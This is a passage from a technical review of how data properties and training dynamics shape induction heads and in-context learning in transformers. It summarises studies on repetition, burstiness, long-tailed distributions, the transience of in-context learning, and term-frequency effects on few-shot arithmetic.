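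In text, clustering and exact copying are nearly the same thing, because two occurrences of the word "leopard" usually consist of the same tokens, whereas two photographs of a leopard differ. Bratulić and colleagues also found many phrases repeated within stretches of 2,048 tokens in Wikipedia and two collections of web text, including some phrases that were 20 tokens long. In a Wikipedia list of centaurs, for example, entry after entry mentions the same wedding and the same battle against the Lapiths. Such repetition may partly explain why burstiness is enough for language models but not for models trained on photographs.

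### Frequency and reliability in text

A repeated word is useful to an induction head only if the next word repeats too. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider built their study of language-model pretraining, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, around this distinction. They define two quantities:

- Frequency, $P(A,B,\ldots,A)$, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context.
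- Reliability, $P(B \mid A,B,\ldots,A)$, is the share of those repeated tokens that the same token follows as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats (the second A, B, E and F), so the frequency is 0.4. Two of these repeats, A and E, are followed by the same token as the first time (B and F). The second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F ends the sequence, so the reliability is 0.5. Multiplying the two numbers gives the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair, here 0.2.

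Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text so that they could vary frequency and reliability independently. They measured how often one token follows another in CC-100, a large collection of web pages, and used these statistics to produce sequences of 64 tokens. The first half of each sequence contained no repeats, and the second half had the chosen frequency and reliability. They trained a two-layer transformer with 50 million weights on each of 60 combinations of frequency (0.01 to 0.9) and reliability (0.1 to 0.9). For each model, they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any attention head. This score is the head's average attention to the correct earlier token in a repeated random sequence.

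Induction heads formed when both values were high enough, and lowering either one far enough prevented them. With $P_A$ for frequency and $P_B$ for reliability, the formula that the researchers fitted to the scores is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472 \ln P_A + 1.251 \ln P_B + 2.322)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The score passes one half at the boundary

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}.$$

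The coefficients make the score more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.3 with a reliability of 0.1, because the product is 0.03 in both cases, but induction heads formed only in the first setting. A head that copies what came next last time is right three times in ten in the first setting and one time in ten in the second. The formula gives scores of about 0.24 and 0.01. The first setting falls slightly below the formula's boundary, which requires a reliability of 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, even though induction heads formed there, so the curve is only approximate near the edge.

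The curve is also not a threshold for real text, since models trained on 64-token contexts from CC-100 formed induction heads below it. The average frequency in these contexts is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07, while the boundary at that frequency is a reliability of about 0.30. One likely reason is that the artificial text gives every token the same chance of being in a repeated pair. In real text, a first name may always come before the same surname, while "the" comes before something different each time. A low average can therefore include many repeats that are almost perfectly reliable. Aoyama and colleagues leave open how much words differ in this respect.

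They also tested repetition in natural text by choosing which 64-token passages to train on. Induction heads became stronger as the share of passages with at least one repeated pair increased, but they did not start to form significantly earlier. No induction heads formed when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair. This is direct evidence that repetition in real text matters for this mechanism. But passages without a repeated pair may also differ in vocabulary and style, so the experiment doesn't isolate repetition as cleanly as one with identical word counts would.

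None of these experiments shows that a model can learn a task from examples. A model can score well on prefix matching without being able to work out that a prompt asks for the colour of a fruit. Aoyama and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot learning depends on other attention heads. The gap between copying and few-shot learning is much smaller in the image experiments, because their few-shot test only requires the model to find a matching image and copy its label.

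### Why induction heads appear suddenly

The loss of a small transformer often stays level for a long time and then drops sharply as an induction head forms. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, studied this in a minimal attention-only network. The network reproduced the effects of burstiness, many classes and skewed frequencies that Chan and colleagues had found. Reddy attributes the sudden change to the chain of operations in an induction head, each of which depends on the others, and models the process with three parameters.

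To see why a chain produces a sudden change, suppose that performance is the product of the strengths of its three parts, all starting at 0.1. Raising one strength to 0.2 improves performance by 0.001. If the other two have already reached 0.9, the same step improves it by 0.081, or 81 times as much. During training, performance therefore improves slowly while every part is weak, and faster once some parts work.

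Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a similar process from gradient descent. Their network has two attention layers. It reads $N$ pairs of items and labels and then has to label a query that exactly matches one of the items. They proved that training can change the network's weights in only 19 independent ways, and found in experiments that just three of these make up the induction head. These three correspond to Reddy's parameters and develop in a fixed order:

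1. The output layer learns to pass on the labels that the second attention layer returns. That layer still averages over the whole context, so the right label makes up only a small part of what it returns. This step takes time proportional to $N$.
2. The second attention layer learns to match the query with the right label. It can do so because even an untrained first layer leaves a faint trace of each item at the label after it. This step takes time proportional to $N^2$.
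3. The first layer learns to attend from each label to the item before it. By now the training signal for this step is strong, so it follows quickly.

The total time is proportional to $N^2$ for large $N$, so doubling the number of pairs makes the process take about four times as long. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that all weights start at zero and that the vectors for different items have nothing in common, but the times measured in training followed the same pattern.

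This result qualifies the idea that neither half of an induction head can develop without the other. A faint signal from the untrained first layer is enough to start this development, at least when the query is an exact copy of an item in the context. If the query is a different photograph of the same kind of object, the network also has to learn from this signal which images belong together. That could explain why learning failed on photographs until Bratulić and colleagues added copies.

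Repetition strengthens the signal. In *The Emergence of Sparse Attention*, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) studied the more general problem of learning to attend to a few relevant positions among many. In their simplest task, the target depends on a single token in the sequence, so the model has to learn both to find that token and to map it to the answer. Again the loss plateaus before it falls, and the time this takes follows power laws whose exponents depend on the task, the architecture and the training method.

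Zucchet and colleagues added two kinds of repetition. In one, the relevant token appears several times in the same sequence, as in a bursty context. In the other, the same token is the relevant one in many different sequences, just as a large body of text may repeat facts about a few famous people. They found that repetition can greatly speed up learning. They confirmed their findings on a task in which the model must recall which item was paired with a given item earlier in the context.

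In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) quantify the effect of repetition within a context. If the pair that answers the query appears $b$ times instead of once, the training signal for the induction head is about $b$ times as strong, provided the context also contains many other pairs. In this theory, every appearance is an exact copy with the same continuation, so the result applies to perfectly reliable repetition and not to clustering in general.

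### Do longer contexts help or hinder?

According to the theory of Muşat and colleagues, a longer context delays the formation of induction heads. Zucchet and colleagues also found that learning takes longer with longer sequences. In language models, however, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed after fewer weight updates when the context was longer, and that none formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

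They summarised the timing in a formula. If each update uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, induction heads start to form after about

$$N_{\text{tokens}} = e^{13.26} \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}$$

tokens of training text, where $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, this gives roughly 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Across 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference.

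The correlation is so high partly because the number of tokens per update varied enormously between the models, and that number affects both of the quantities being compared. A stricter test is to predict the number of updates for models the researchers left out when fitting the formula. In that test, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still very good for a formula that uses only two settings known before training starts.

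The disagreement about context length comes partly from the choice of units. According to the formula, doubling the context reduces the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by about 35%. Each update then covers twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens rises by about 30%. Measured in tokens, longer contexts therefore delay induction heads in language models as well.

A longer context also affects the tasks differently. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, the model makes one prediction per sequence and each sequence has only one relevant pair, so extra pairs only make that pair harder to find. A language model predicts every token, so a longer context gives it more predictions to learn from in each update. The longer context also contains more repetition. In CC-100, going from 64 to 1,024 tokens raises the frequency from 0.17 to 0.46 and the reliability from 0.07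 to 0.14.

Aoyama and colleagues propose that these advantages outweigh the harder search at first but eventually level off. In some of their runs with very long contexts, the trend reversed and induction heads formed later, as this account predicts. They present the account only as a plausible explanation, because they haven't shown that the harder search caused the delay or that the reversal happens in other settings.

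Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness acts like a shorter context, because the model has less to search through when related items occur close together. If they are right, natural text offers the advantages of a long context while keeping much of the relevant material nearby. Other ways of favouring nearby tokens, such as a different method of encoding positions, could then also help induction heads form, but the researchers leave this for future work.

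### What a long tail adds

Musat and colleagues (2026) calculated how much rare items help a network that can either recall the usual partner of a token from its weights or find its partner in the context. It learns to recall common pairs first. After that, the training signal for the induction head shrinks to a fraction

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

of its original strength. Here $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens, and $f_v$ is how often a common token has a partner other than its usual one. If 10% of tokens are rare and common tokens always keep the same partner, a tenth of the signal remains. If common tokens have a different partner 20% of the time, the fraction rises to 0.28. With no rare tokens and no changing partners, almost nothing is left for the induction head to learn from.

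This theory gives a mathematical reason for two of Chan and colleagues' findings, that rare classes and changing labels both favour in-context learning. However, it assumes an extreme case in which each rare token appears in only one sequence and all common tokens are equally common. It therefore explains why rare items help, but not why token frequencies should follow a Zipfian distribution in particular.

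Aoyama and colleagues tested the shape of the distribution more directly. They built nine artificial languages in which token frequencies were uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian. In some of the languages each token influenced the next, and in some of those the tokens also fell into categories that behaved similarly, a little like nouns and verbs. When frequency and reliability were both 0.1, induction heads formed in none of the languages. When both were 0.9, they formed in all six languages where each token influenced the next, whatever the distribution. The shape mattered only near the boundary between these outcomes. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in the Zipfian language with categories.

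Models trained on the three languages without any influence between neighbouring tokens never had heads that scored well on prefix matching, but other measures showed some copying at the highest rates of repetition. The researchers don't know why. The finding about distribution shape is more secure, since the same Zipfian language near the boundary stood out on every measure they used.

On Omniglot, Bratulić and colleagues compared balanced and Zipfian training sets with the same number of drawings. The models trained on Zipfian data were better at in-context learning, but those sets also had more than twice as many classes (for example, 1,551 instead of 600), and having more classes helps regardless of the skew. Balanced data with exact copies did better than skewed data without them. A long tail therefore seems to matter less than repetition in both images and text, at least for whether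 in-context learning forms.

A heavy tail in the training distribution can influence which tasks a trained model handles. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) studies distributions of tasks instead of words. In one experiment, each task is a linear function that the model must infer from up to 64 examples. Functions with moderate coefficients are common in training and those with extreme coefficients are rare, but with a heavy tail the extreme ones still appear occasionally.

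Their theory assumes that the model has become an ideal Bayesian predictor. After $T$ observations from a task $\theta^*$, the error in identifying the task is at most about

$$\frac{c}{T}\,\ln\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)},$$

where $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the probability density of that task in the training distribution and $c$ is a constant. Rarer tasks therefore need more examples. For a task far from the centre, this bound grows with the square of the distance if the training distribution is normal, but only with the logarithm of the distance if it is a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution. Making the distance ten times as large multiplies the normal distribution's bound by about a hundred, while the other bound only increases by a constant amount.

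Heavy tails can be a disadvantage when the model has trained on a limited number of tasks, because a few extreme tasks can distort what it learns. Its performance on the training tasks may then be a poor guide to its performance on new ones. Azizian and Hasan prove an upper bound on the gap between the two, which shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks. The bound holds except with a small probability $\delta$, and it contains a factor $\delta^{-1/q}$, where $q$ is smaller for heavier tails. For $\delta = 0.001$, this factor alone is about 32 when $q$ is 2 and about 2 when $q$ is 10.

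Their experiments with small transformers agree with both predictions. When training supplied a new function at every step, models trained on light-tailed distributions did best on test functions close to the centre, and models trained on heavy-tailed distributions did best on those far away. When training reused a small number of functions, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. In another experiment, which involved predicting random processes over time, the model needed more tasks when later values depended more strongly on earlier ones. Cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when this dependence was strongest, but barely changed the error when it was weakest.

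Azizian and Hasan connect their trade-off to the Omniglot experiments, where more skew helped in-context learning up to a point and then harmed it. The resemblance may be superficial. On Omniglot the harm came from memorising the common classes, whereas in the theory of heavy tails it comes from having too few tasks to represent the rare ones well. More training data with the same skew would ease the shortage of tasks but not the memorising, because the common classes would remain just as common.

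## Why can in-context learning disappear as training goes on?

The original Omniglot study stopped training after 500,000 steps. When researchers trained the same kind of model for up to 50 million steps, in-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded. Researchers call this loss transience. Burstiness and a long tail can't explain it alone, because these properties of the data stayed the same throughout training. An explanation based on the data must also explain what else the network learns from the data, and how quickly.

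### A peak and a slow decline

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used settings that had strongly favoured in-context learning in the original study: a 12-layer transformer, 1,600 equally common classes and only bursty sequences. In-context accuracy peaked after the point where that study had stopped, then gradually declined. Meanwhile, in-weights accuracy rose slowly and the training loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would have seen steady improvement.

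The original study had already reported some decline in models trained on fewer bursty sequences, where the context often lacked the right label, but in the new runs the context always contained it. Singh and colleagues conjecture that copying still has a small disadvantage because attention always leaves a little weight on irrelevant positions. The model therefore can't become completely certain of the label it copies, so training would continue to reward any strategy that gets closer to certainty.

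Making the model deeper had no consistent effect, but changing the data affected the timing. With more classes, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly. A Zipf exponent of 1 greatly delayed the peak and made the decline gentle, while at an exponent of 2 in-context learning never appeared. Moderate skew therefore postpones the loss without preventing it, so the balance of abilities that the original study found at an exponent of 1 may depend partly on when training stopped.

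The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. At moderate strengths, it kept in-context learning from declining for as long as the runs lasted, and in-weights learning faded instead. At higher strengths, in-context learning became transient again. When Singh and colleagues penalised only the MLP layers or only the image network, in-context learning lasted longer, but penalising only the attention layers didn't help. Earlier research had found that MLP layers store memorised information, so these results suggest that in-context learning fades because memorising competes with it.

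### How the two strategies compete and help each other

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied what replaces in-context learning by reproducing its disappearance in a network with two attention layers and no MLPs (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*). Each context had two labelled drawings, one from the same class as the query.

The later strategy was a hybrid in which the model used its weights to pick out the query's usual label from the labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. When the right label was missing from the context, the trained model did barely better than chance, so it wasn't simply recalling labels. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong drawing, the model chose it 98.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

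Swapping the two labels in the context shows which strategy the model is using. A model that learns in context gives the swapped label, while one using the hybrid strategy gives the label it learned in training. The model in the study learned in context early on and used the hybrid strategy later. In between, from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present.

Both rely on the same second-layer heads, which attend from the query to a label and copy it, but they differ in the first layer. At first, the first-layer heads act as previous-token heads, so the second layer can find the label whose drawing resembles the query. Later, the first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself, and the second layer finds the label paired with the query in training. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by putting the final second-layer weights into earlier versions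 of the network, which barely changed its behaviour except at the very start of training. When they instead froze the first layer at some point in training, the network's behaviour stayed as it was at that point.

The strategies compete for the first layer, but they also help each other. A new network learned very slowly when Singh and colleagues trained it on sequences with reshuffled labels, which only in-context learning can solve. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. That second layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the test with second layers from networks trained only on data that in-context learning couldn't solve. Layers taken after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not.

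In-context learning thus appears partway through the slower development of its eventual replacement. Singh and colleagues borrow the word "coopetition" from game theory for this mixture of cooperation and competition. A simplified version of their mathematical model is

$$L = (E_1 + \mu)\,E_2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert^2 \lVert d\rVert^2 .$$

$E_1$ and $E_2$ are the errors of the in-context and hybrid mechanisms. The vectors $a$ and $d$ represent the two uses of the first layer, and both errors also depend on shared vectors that represent the second layer. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at once. If $\mu$ is above zero, some loss remains even when the in-context mechanism is perfect, so the slower hybrid eventually replaces it. If $\mu$ is zero, whichever mechanism forms first can stay, and in the real network in-context learning persisted when the context contained an exact copy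 of the query.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

On Omniglot, having more classes delays the loss of in-context learning. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied a related effect in a setting where the best possible predictions can be calculated. Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. The prompt gives up to 16 examples of inputs $x$ with outputs $y = w^\top x$ plus noise, and the model has to predict the next output. Training uses a fixed set of $M$ tasks but draws new examples every time. Task diversity is the number of tasks, $M$.

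Two Bayesian predictors serve as references. The first assumes that the task is one of the $M$ training tasks, and estimates $w$ as

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A training task gets more weight the better it fits the examples. The second predictor, ridge regression, assumes only that $w$ comes from the normal distribution that also supplied the training tasks. Suppose the training tasks were two lines with slopes 1 and 3, and the examples in the prompt came from a line with slope 1.5. The first predictor would settle on a slope of 1 however many examples it had, while ridge regression would approach 1.5.

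With few training tasks, up to about 64, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and failed on new tasks. With many, it matched ridge regression and solved new tasks. The threshold for this change was between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. With between about a thousand tasks and the threshold number, more training made the model less like ridge regression. Above the threshold, more training made it more like ridge regression, which is surprising because the first predictor always has the lowest possible training loss.

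In Pan and colleagues' terms, the first predictor does task recognition and ridge regression does task learning. Both use the prompt, so a model that switches from ridge regression to the first predictor loses only its ability to learn new tasks. Xie and colleagues describe in-context learning as inferring which of the training tasks the prompt contains, but the result shows that this description fits only below the threshold.

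Stronger regularisation lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Making a small model deeper or wider raised the threshold. The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the length of $w$, from about $2^{14}$ tasks when $w$ had 8 numbers to about $2^{16}$ when it had 32, far more slowly than the space of possible tasks.

### Which strategy wins?

One might suppose that a network uses the context only when it has no room to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argue that speed matters instead. In their simplified network, an attention head learns to use the context while a separate MLP memorises $M$ pairs of items and labels, and the network adds their outputs. The attention head gets its training signal from whatever loss the MLP has not yet removed. In-context learning therefore forms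 only if

$$t_{\text{ICL}} < t_{\text{mem}}, \qquad t_{\text{ICL}} \propto C, \qquad t_{\text{mem}} \propto M^{0.7},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the context, $t_{\text{ICL}}$ is the time in-context learning would take to form without memorising, and $t_{\text{mem}}$ measures how long the MLP takes to memorise the pairs. Nguyen and Reddy measured the exponent 0.7 in separate MLPs that had room for every pair, so capacity was not the limit.

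The theory predicts that the threshold number of training pairs grows as $C^{1.43}$. Experiments with a full one-layer transformer gave an exponent of 1.41. With 100 pairs in the context, the threshold was about 10,000 training pairs. Near this threshold, some random starting points led to in-context learning and others to memorising, with few results in between.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They compare a memorising predictor, which knows the $M$ training tasks, with a generalising one, which knows only the distribution behind them. After $n$ training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

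$$\eta = \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K .$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and $\Delta K$ measures its extra complexity. Early in training, the complexity term is larger and the model generalises. As $n$ grows, the loss term overtakes it and the model shifts to memorising. More tasks make the memorising predictor more complex and usually reduce its advantage in loss, so the shift takes longer.

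Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on linear regression, classification and a task in which the model estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a sequence of draws. After they fitted three constants in each setting, the predicted balance between the two strategies had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the transformers' behaviour. The fit is impressive, but they estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing code and data for it, and they acknowledge that this may not reflect how hard the predictor is for a transformer to implement.

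Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the order of the strategies without fitting constants. Their data source is the urn task in another form. It has $M$ topics, each a fixed set of probabilities for $V$ words, and every document draws its $T$ words from a single topic. For an unfamiliar topic, the best prediction after $t$ words is

$$p(a) = \frac{\text{count of } a + 1}{t + V}.$$

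If a word has occurred 3 times in 10 and the vocabulary has 32 words, its probability is $4/42$, or about 0.10. This in-context rule doesn't depend on the training topics. The specialised predictor instead works out which training topic the document comes from and uses that topic's probabilities, which it first has to learn. After $N$ training documents, the loss of an ideal learner exceeds that of the specialised predictor by about

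$$\frac{M(V-1)}{2NT}.$$

The central quantity is therefore $NT/(MV)$, the number of training tokens per parameter of the data source. With 512 topics, 32 words and 128 tokens per document, the source has about 16,000 parameters, and the training tokens outnumber them after roughly 128 documents. Doubling the number of topics doubles the number of documents required. The in-context rule is the same for every topic, so learning it takes the same amount of data however many topics there are, and with enough topics the model learns it first.

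One-layer transformers followed these predictions closely. Their loss on new topics fell at first and then rose steeply once the tokens outnumbered the parameters. Cagnetta and Christensen object to calling the later strategy memorising, because the model stores topics rather than documents and still does well on new documents about those topics.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ on whether in-context learning lasts when a model keeps training on a fixed set of tasks. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, it persists unless regularisation shrinks the attention weights. But in the 2023 experiments it faded without regularisation, and penalising only the attention layers made little difference. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the model will slowly drift towards memorising, even with many tasks, unless the two predictors become almost identical. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude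 that the loss is inevitable with enough data, unless something limits the model's parameters or training.

A simple count of parameters doesn't easily explain the regression results. At $2^{15}$ tasks, the data source has about 262,000 parameters, and the model trained on about two billion outputs, nearly 8,000 per parameter, yet it still behaved like ridge regression. The model may have been too small or its training too short to specialise, or the rule may not carry over from topics to regression. Raventós and colleagues trained smaller models for two million steps and the threshold didn't move. But Wurgaft and colleagues saw the slow drift at high diversity in their urn task, and they dispute the claim that more training only brings such models closer to generalising.

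Wurgaft and colleagues also found that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, while Cagnetta and Christensen found that the data needed for specialisation grow in proportion to that number. Wurgaft and colleagues counted training steps, while Cagnetta and Christensen counted documents in a fixed corpus and chose the best checkpoint for each corpus size. Both results can be true if a network needs more steps than an ideal learner to extract the same information.

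Nguyen and Reddy's theory and the coopetition experiments conflict more directly over what happens when memorising is impossible. In the theory, this should speed up in-context learning, because the MLP no longer takes away any of the training signal. In the experiments, it slowed in-context learning down. The difference is probably due to the architecture. Nguyen and Reddy put each item and its label into a single token, so one attention layer is enough and the two strategies have no second layer to share. Their theory may be right for that network but not account for the cooperation in deeper ones. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines the circuits themselves in models trained on Markov chains.

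### Transience in models trained on real text

Singh and colleagues did not test language models in their 2023 study. They suggested that nobody had yet documented language models losing in-context learning during training because text has many distinct words and a Zipfian distribution, both of which delay the loss.

The clearest evidence that in-context learning can disappear comes from Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*. They studied saved versions of MultiBERT, a family of models trained on books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words. At each stage of training, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations to tell nouns from adjectives. They then tested it on sentences such as "The dog is happy", with random vectors in place of the noun and the adjective, so that only a vector's position revealed its part of speech. Accuracy on this test rose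 sharply early in training and then fell to chance. They report the same kind of loss in Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next token.

With real words, the change was slower. At first, the activations in a middle layer, which can use context, revealed a word's part of speech much better than the word embeddings alone. This advantage almost vanished during training, sooner for common words than for rare ones. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the models increasingly relied on a word's usual part of speech rather than its position.

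These results show that models trained on real text shift towards stored information, but they don't show a loss of few-shot accuracy. The advantage of context can shrink simply because the embeddings improve. Random vectors become less like the trained embeddings over time, so a model may fail on them while still handling any real word in context. In small models, Anand and colleagues prevented the loss by resetting the embeddings every 1,000 steps, so that unfamiliar vectors kept appearing during training. L2 regularisation did not prevent it.

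On tasks given through examples, however, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found that in-context performance developed as training went on. They tested Pythia models of many sizes at successive stages of pretraining, and performance developed gradually on complex tasks and more abruptly on simple patterns. These models may not have trained long enough to lose the ability. We can't yet use the theories to check this, because they depend on the number of tasks in the training data, and as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them.

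## Do models do better in context when a task's terms are frequent in the training text?

Nobody has found a good way to count the tasks in a large body of text, but anyone who has the text can count its words. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) used such counts to test whether a model's few-shot arithmetic depends on how common the numbers are in its training data. They tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and two smaller models, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B. All three are now old and weak, but their developers had published the training text, the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents.

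### Arithmetic with common and less common numbers

Razeghi and colleagues built 11 datasets. Two contain multiplication and addition problems, such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number is below 100 and the second is between 1 and 50. Two more contain the same problems with "#" in place of the operation, so the model has to infer from the examples whether to add or multiply. The other seven ask for conversions between units of time, such as minutes into seconds. The prompts included 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 worked examples.

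For every number, the researchers counted its occurrences in the Pile. They also counted how often combinations of terms appeared within five words of each other. Their main measure is the performance gap,

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\Omega_{>90\%}) - \text{Acc}(\Omega_{<10\%}),$$

where $\Omega$ is the list of terms sorted by frequency, $\Omega_{>90\%}$ is its most frequent tenth and $\Omega_{<10\%}$ its least frequent tenth. In the multiplication dataset there are about a hundred first numbers, so each tenth contains about ten. If a model solved 85% of the problems that start with one of the ten most common numbers and 15% of those that start with one of the ten least common, the gap would be 70 points.

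GPT-J's results on the arithmetic datasets include these:

| Task | Examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap by first number | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 30.8 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 31.0 |
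| Multiplication with "#" | 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Multiplication with "#" | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 42.6 |
| Addition with "#" | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 28.3 |
| Addition with "#" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 49.9 |

The last column sorts the problems by how often the first number and the correct answer appear close together. With two examples, the multiplication gap on this measure was 89.9 points, so GPT-J solved at most about one in ten of the problems in the lowest tenth. Accuracy differed by over 20 points between the number 24 and the less common 23. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well with both.

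### Finding the operation or working out the answer

GPT-J's accuracy on addition rose from 1.6% without examples to 88.2% with two. Two examples can't teach a model to add, so this improvement is a case of task recognition. The accuracy gap between common and rare first numbers also doubled, but low accuracy had limited the gap without examples. With an average accuracy of 1.6%, the gap could be at most 16 points, even if every correct answer was for a first number in the most frequent tenth. The doubling therefore doesn't mean that the examples made the model more dependent on common numbers.

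The researchers drew the examples in the prompts at random, and the gap depends only on the frequency of the numbers in the query. Common and rare queries therefore followed equally helpful examples on average, so frequency must have had its effect when the model applied the examples to the query. This design can't show whether rare numbers in the examples make a task harder to identify.

With 16 examples, GPT-J solved 88.6% of additions written with "plus" but only 26.2% of those written with "#". It could do the sums, so with "#" it must usually have failed to apply the right operation. If it applied the right operation equally often whatever the numbers, it would do so in 26.2/88.6, or about 30%, of cases, and the gap by first number and answer would shrink from 31.0 points with "plus" to about 9 with "#". The actual gap with "#" was 49.9 points. The same calculation for multiplication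 predicts a gap of 22 points, but the actual gap was 42.6. Frequency is therefore related to whether the model uses the right operation on a query, as well as to whether it gets the arithmetic right.

Razeghi and colleagues suspect that the model was matching patterns from its training text. If a number often appears near the correct answer in that text, a model could produce the answer without working out what "#" means. The addition results fit this idea. As the number of examples rose from 2 to 16, the accuracy gap between frequent and rare pairings of first number and answer grew from 28.3 to 49.9 points, so the extra examples helped most where the pairing was common in the Pile.

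Converting decades to years was the one task where the gap almost disappeared with more examples. With two examples, GPT-J was 76.5% accurate and had gaps of 39 to 47 points, depending on the combination of terms counted. With four, it was 96.7% accurate and the largest gap was 2.9 points, though a gap of up to 33 points was possible at that accuracy. With eight, it was 99.6% accurate and all the gaps were zero, but this means little because with so few errors the gap could not have exceeded 4 points. The conversion only requires adding a zero to the end of a number, and the model seems to have learned to do that for common and less common numbers alike. Razeghi and colleagues also consider that they may have counted the wrong terms for this task.

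### Small numbers, floors and ceilings

These results are correlations, and frequent numbers also tend to be easier to calculate with. According to the review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in training text. Multiplying by 10 takes fewer steps than multiplying by 87, so a model that actually calculates but sometimes makes mistakes would also do better on common numbers. Sorting by the first number and the answer makes this problem worse, because small answers are common and come from easy problems. Comparing 23 with 24 is more convincing because they are almost the same size, but it is only one pair. A better test would compare many numbers of similar size and roundness but different frequency, or use combinations of random tokens that the model cannot have memorised.

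The gap also depends on a model's overall accuracy. It has to be small when the model gets almost everything wrong or almost everything right, so it may widen and then narrow as a model improves, even if the model's reliance on familiar numbers stays the same.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the multiplication test on models of different sizes at several points in training. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order. With four examples, the 12-billion-weight model's accuracy gap between frequent and rare terms grew from 13.2 points early in training to 75.6 at the end. With no examples, it grew from 5.4 to 42.2, so a large gap doesn't require in-context learning. The 160-million-weight model ended with a gap of only 8.6 points with four examples. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the correlation emerges in larger models, but the smaller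 ones rarely got an answer right, so they could hardly have shown a large gap.

Razeghi and colleagues used only terms from the 200 most frequent, so even their "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. They compared very common numbers with fairly common ones, and a wider range might have shown a larger effect. Each unit-conversion dataset contains at most 100 problems, so a tenth is ten problems or fewer, and the gaps vary widely. For weeks to days, the gap by number and unit was 70.6 points with eight examples and 22.1 with sixteen.

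The researchers say that they are not making a causal claim and may have missed confounding factors. They also point out that a gap of zero wouldn't prove that a model reasons, though they think reasoning may require one. That requirement seems too strict, because people who understand multiplication also make more mistakes with unfamiliar numbers.

In one contrary result, *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no consistent advantage for common numbers in text embedding models, which turn a passage into a vector instead of continuing it. This is weak evidence against a frequency effect in few-shot arithmetic, because the models weren't learning from examples in a prompt, and the study estimated frequency from the length of each number's vector instead of counting occurrences in the training text.

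### Testing cause and effect with facts

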